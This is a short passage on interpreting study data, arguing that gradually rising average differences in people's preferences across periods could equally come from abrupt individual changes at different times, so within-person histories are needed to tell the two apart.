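The differences were also larger between the first and last periods than between the first and second, which fits the study's claim that preferences drift gradually. But these are averages over many people. If each person had changed abruptly once, at different times, the average difference would also have risen gradually, because more people would have changed by each later period. Distinguishing gradual from abrupt change would require looking for jumps within each person's history.
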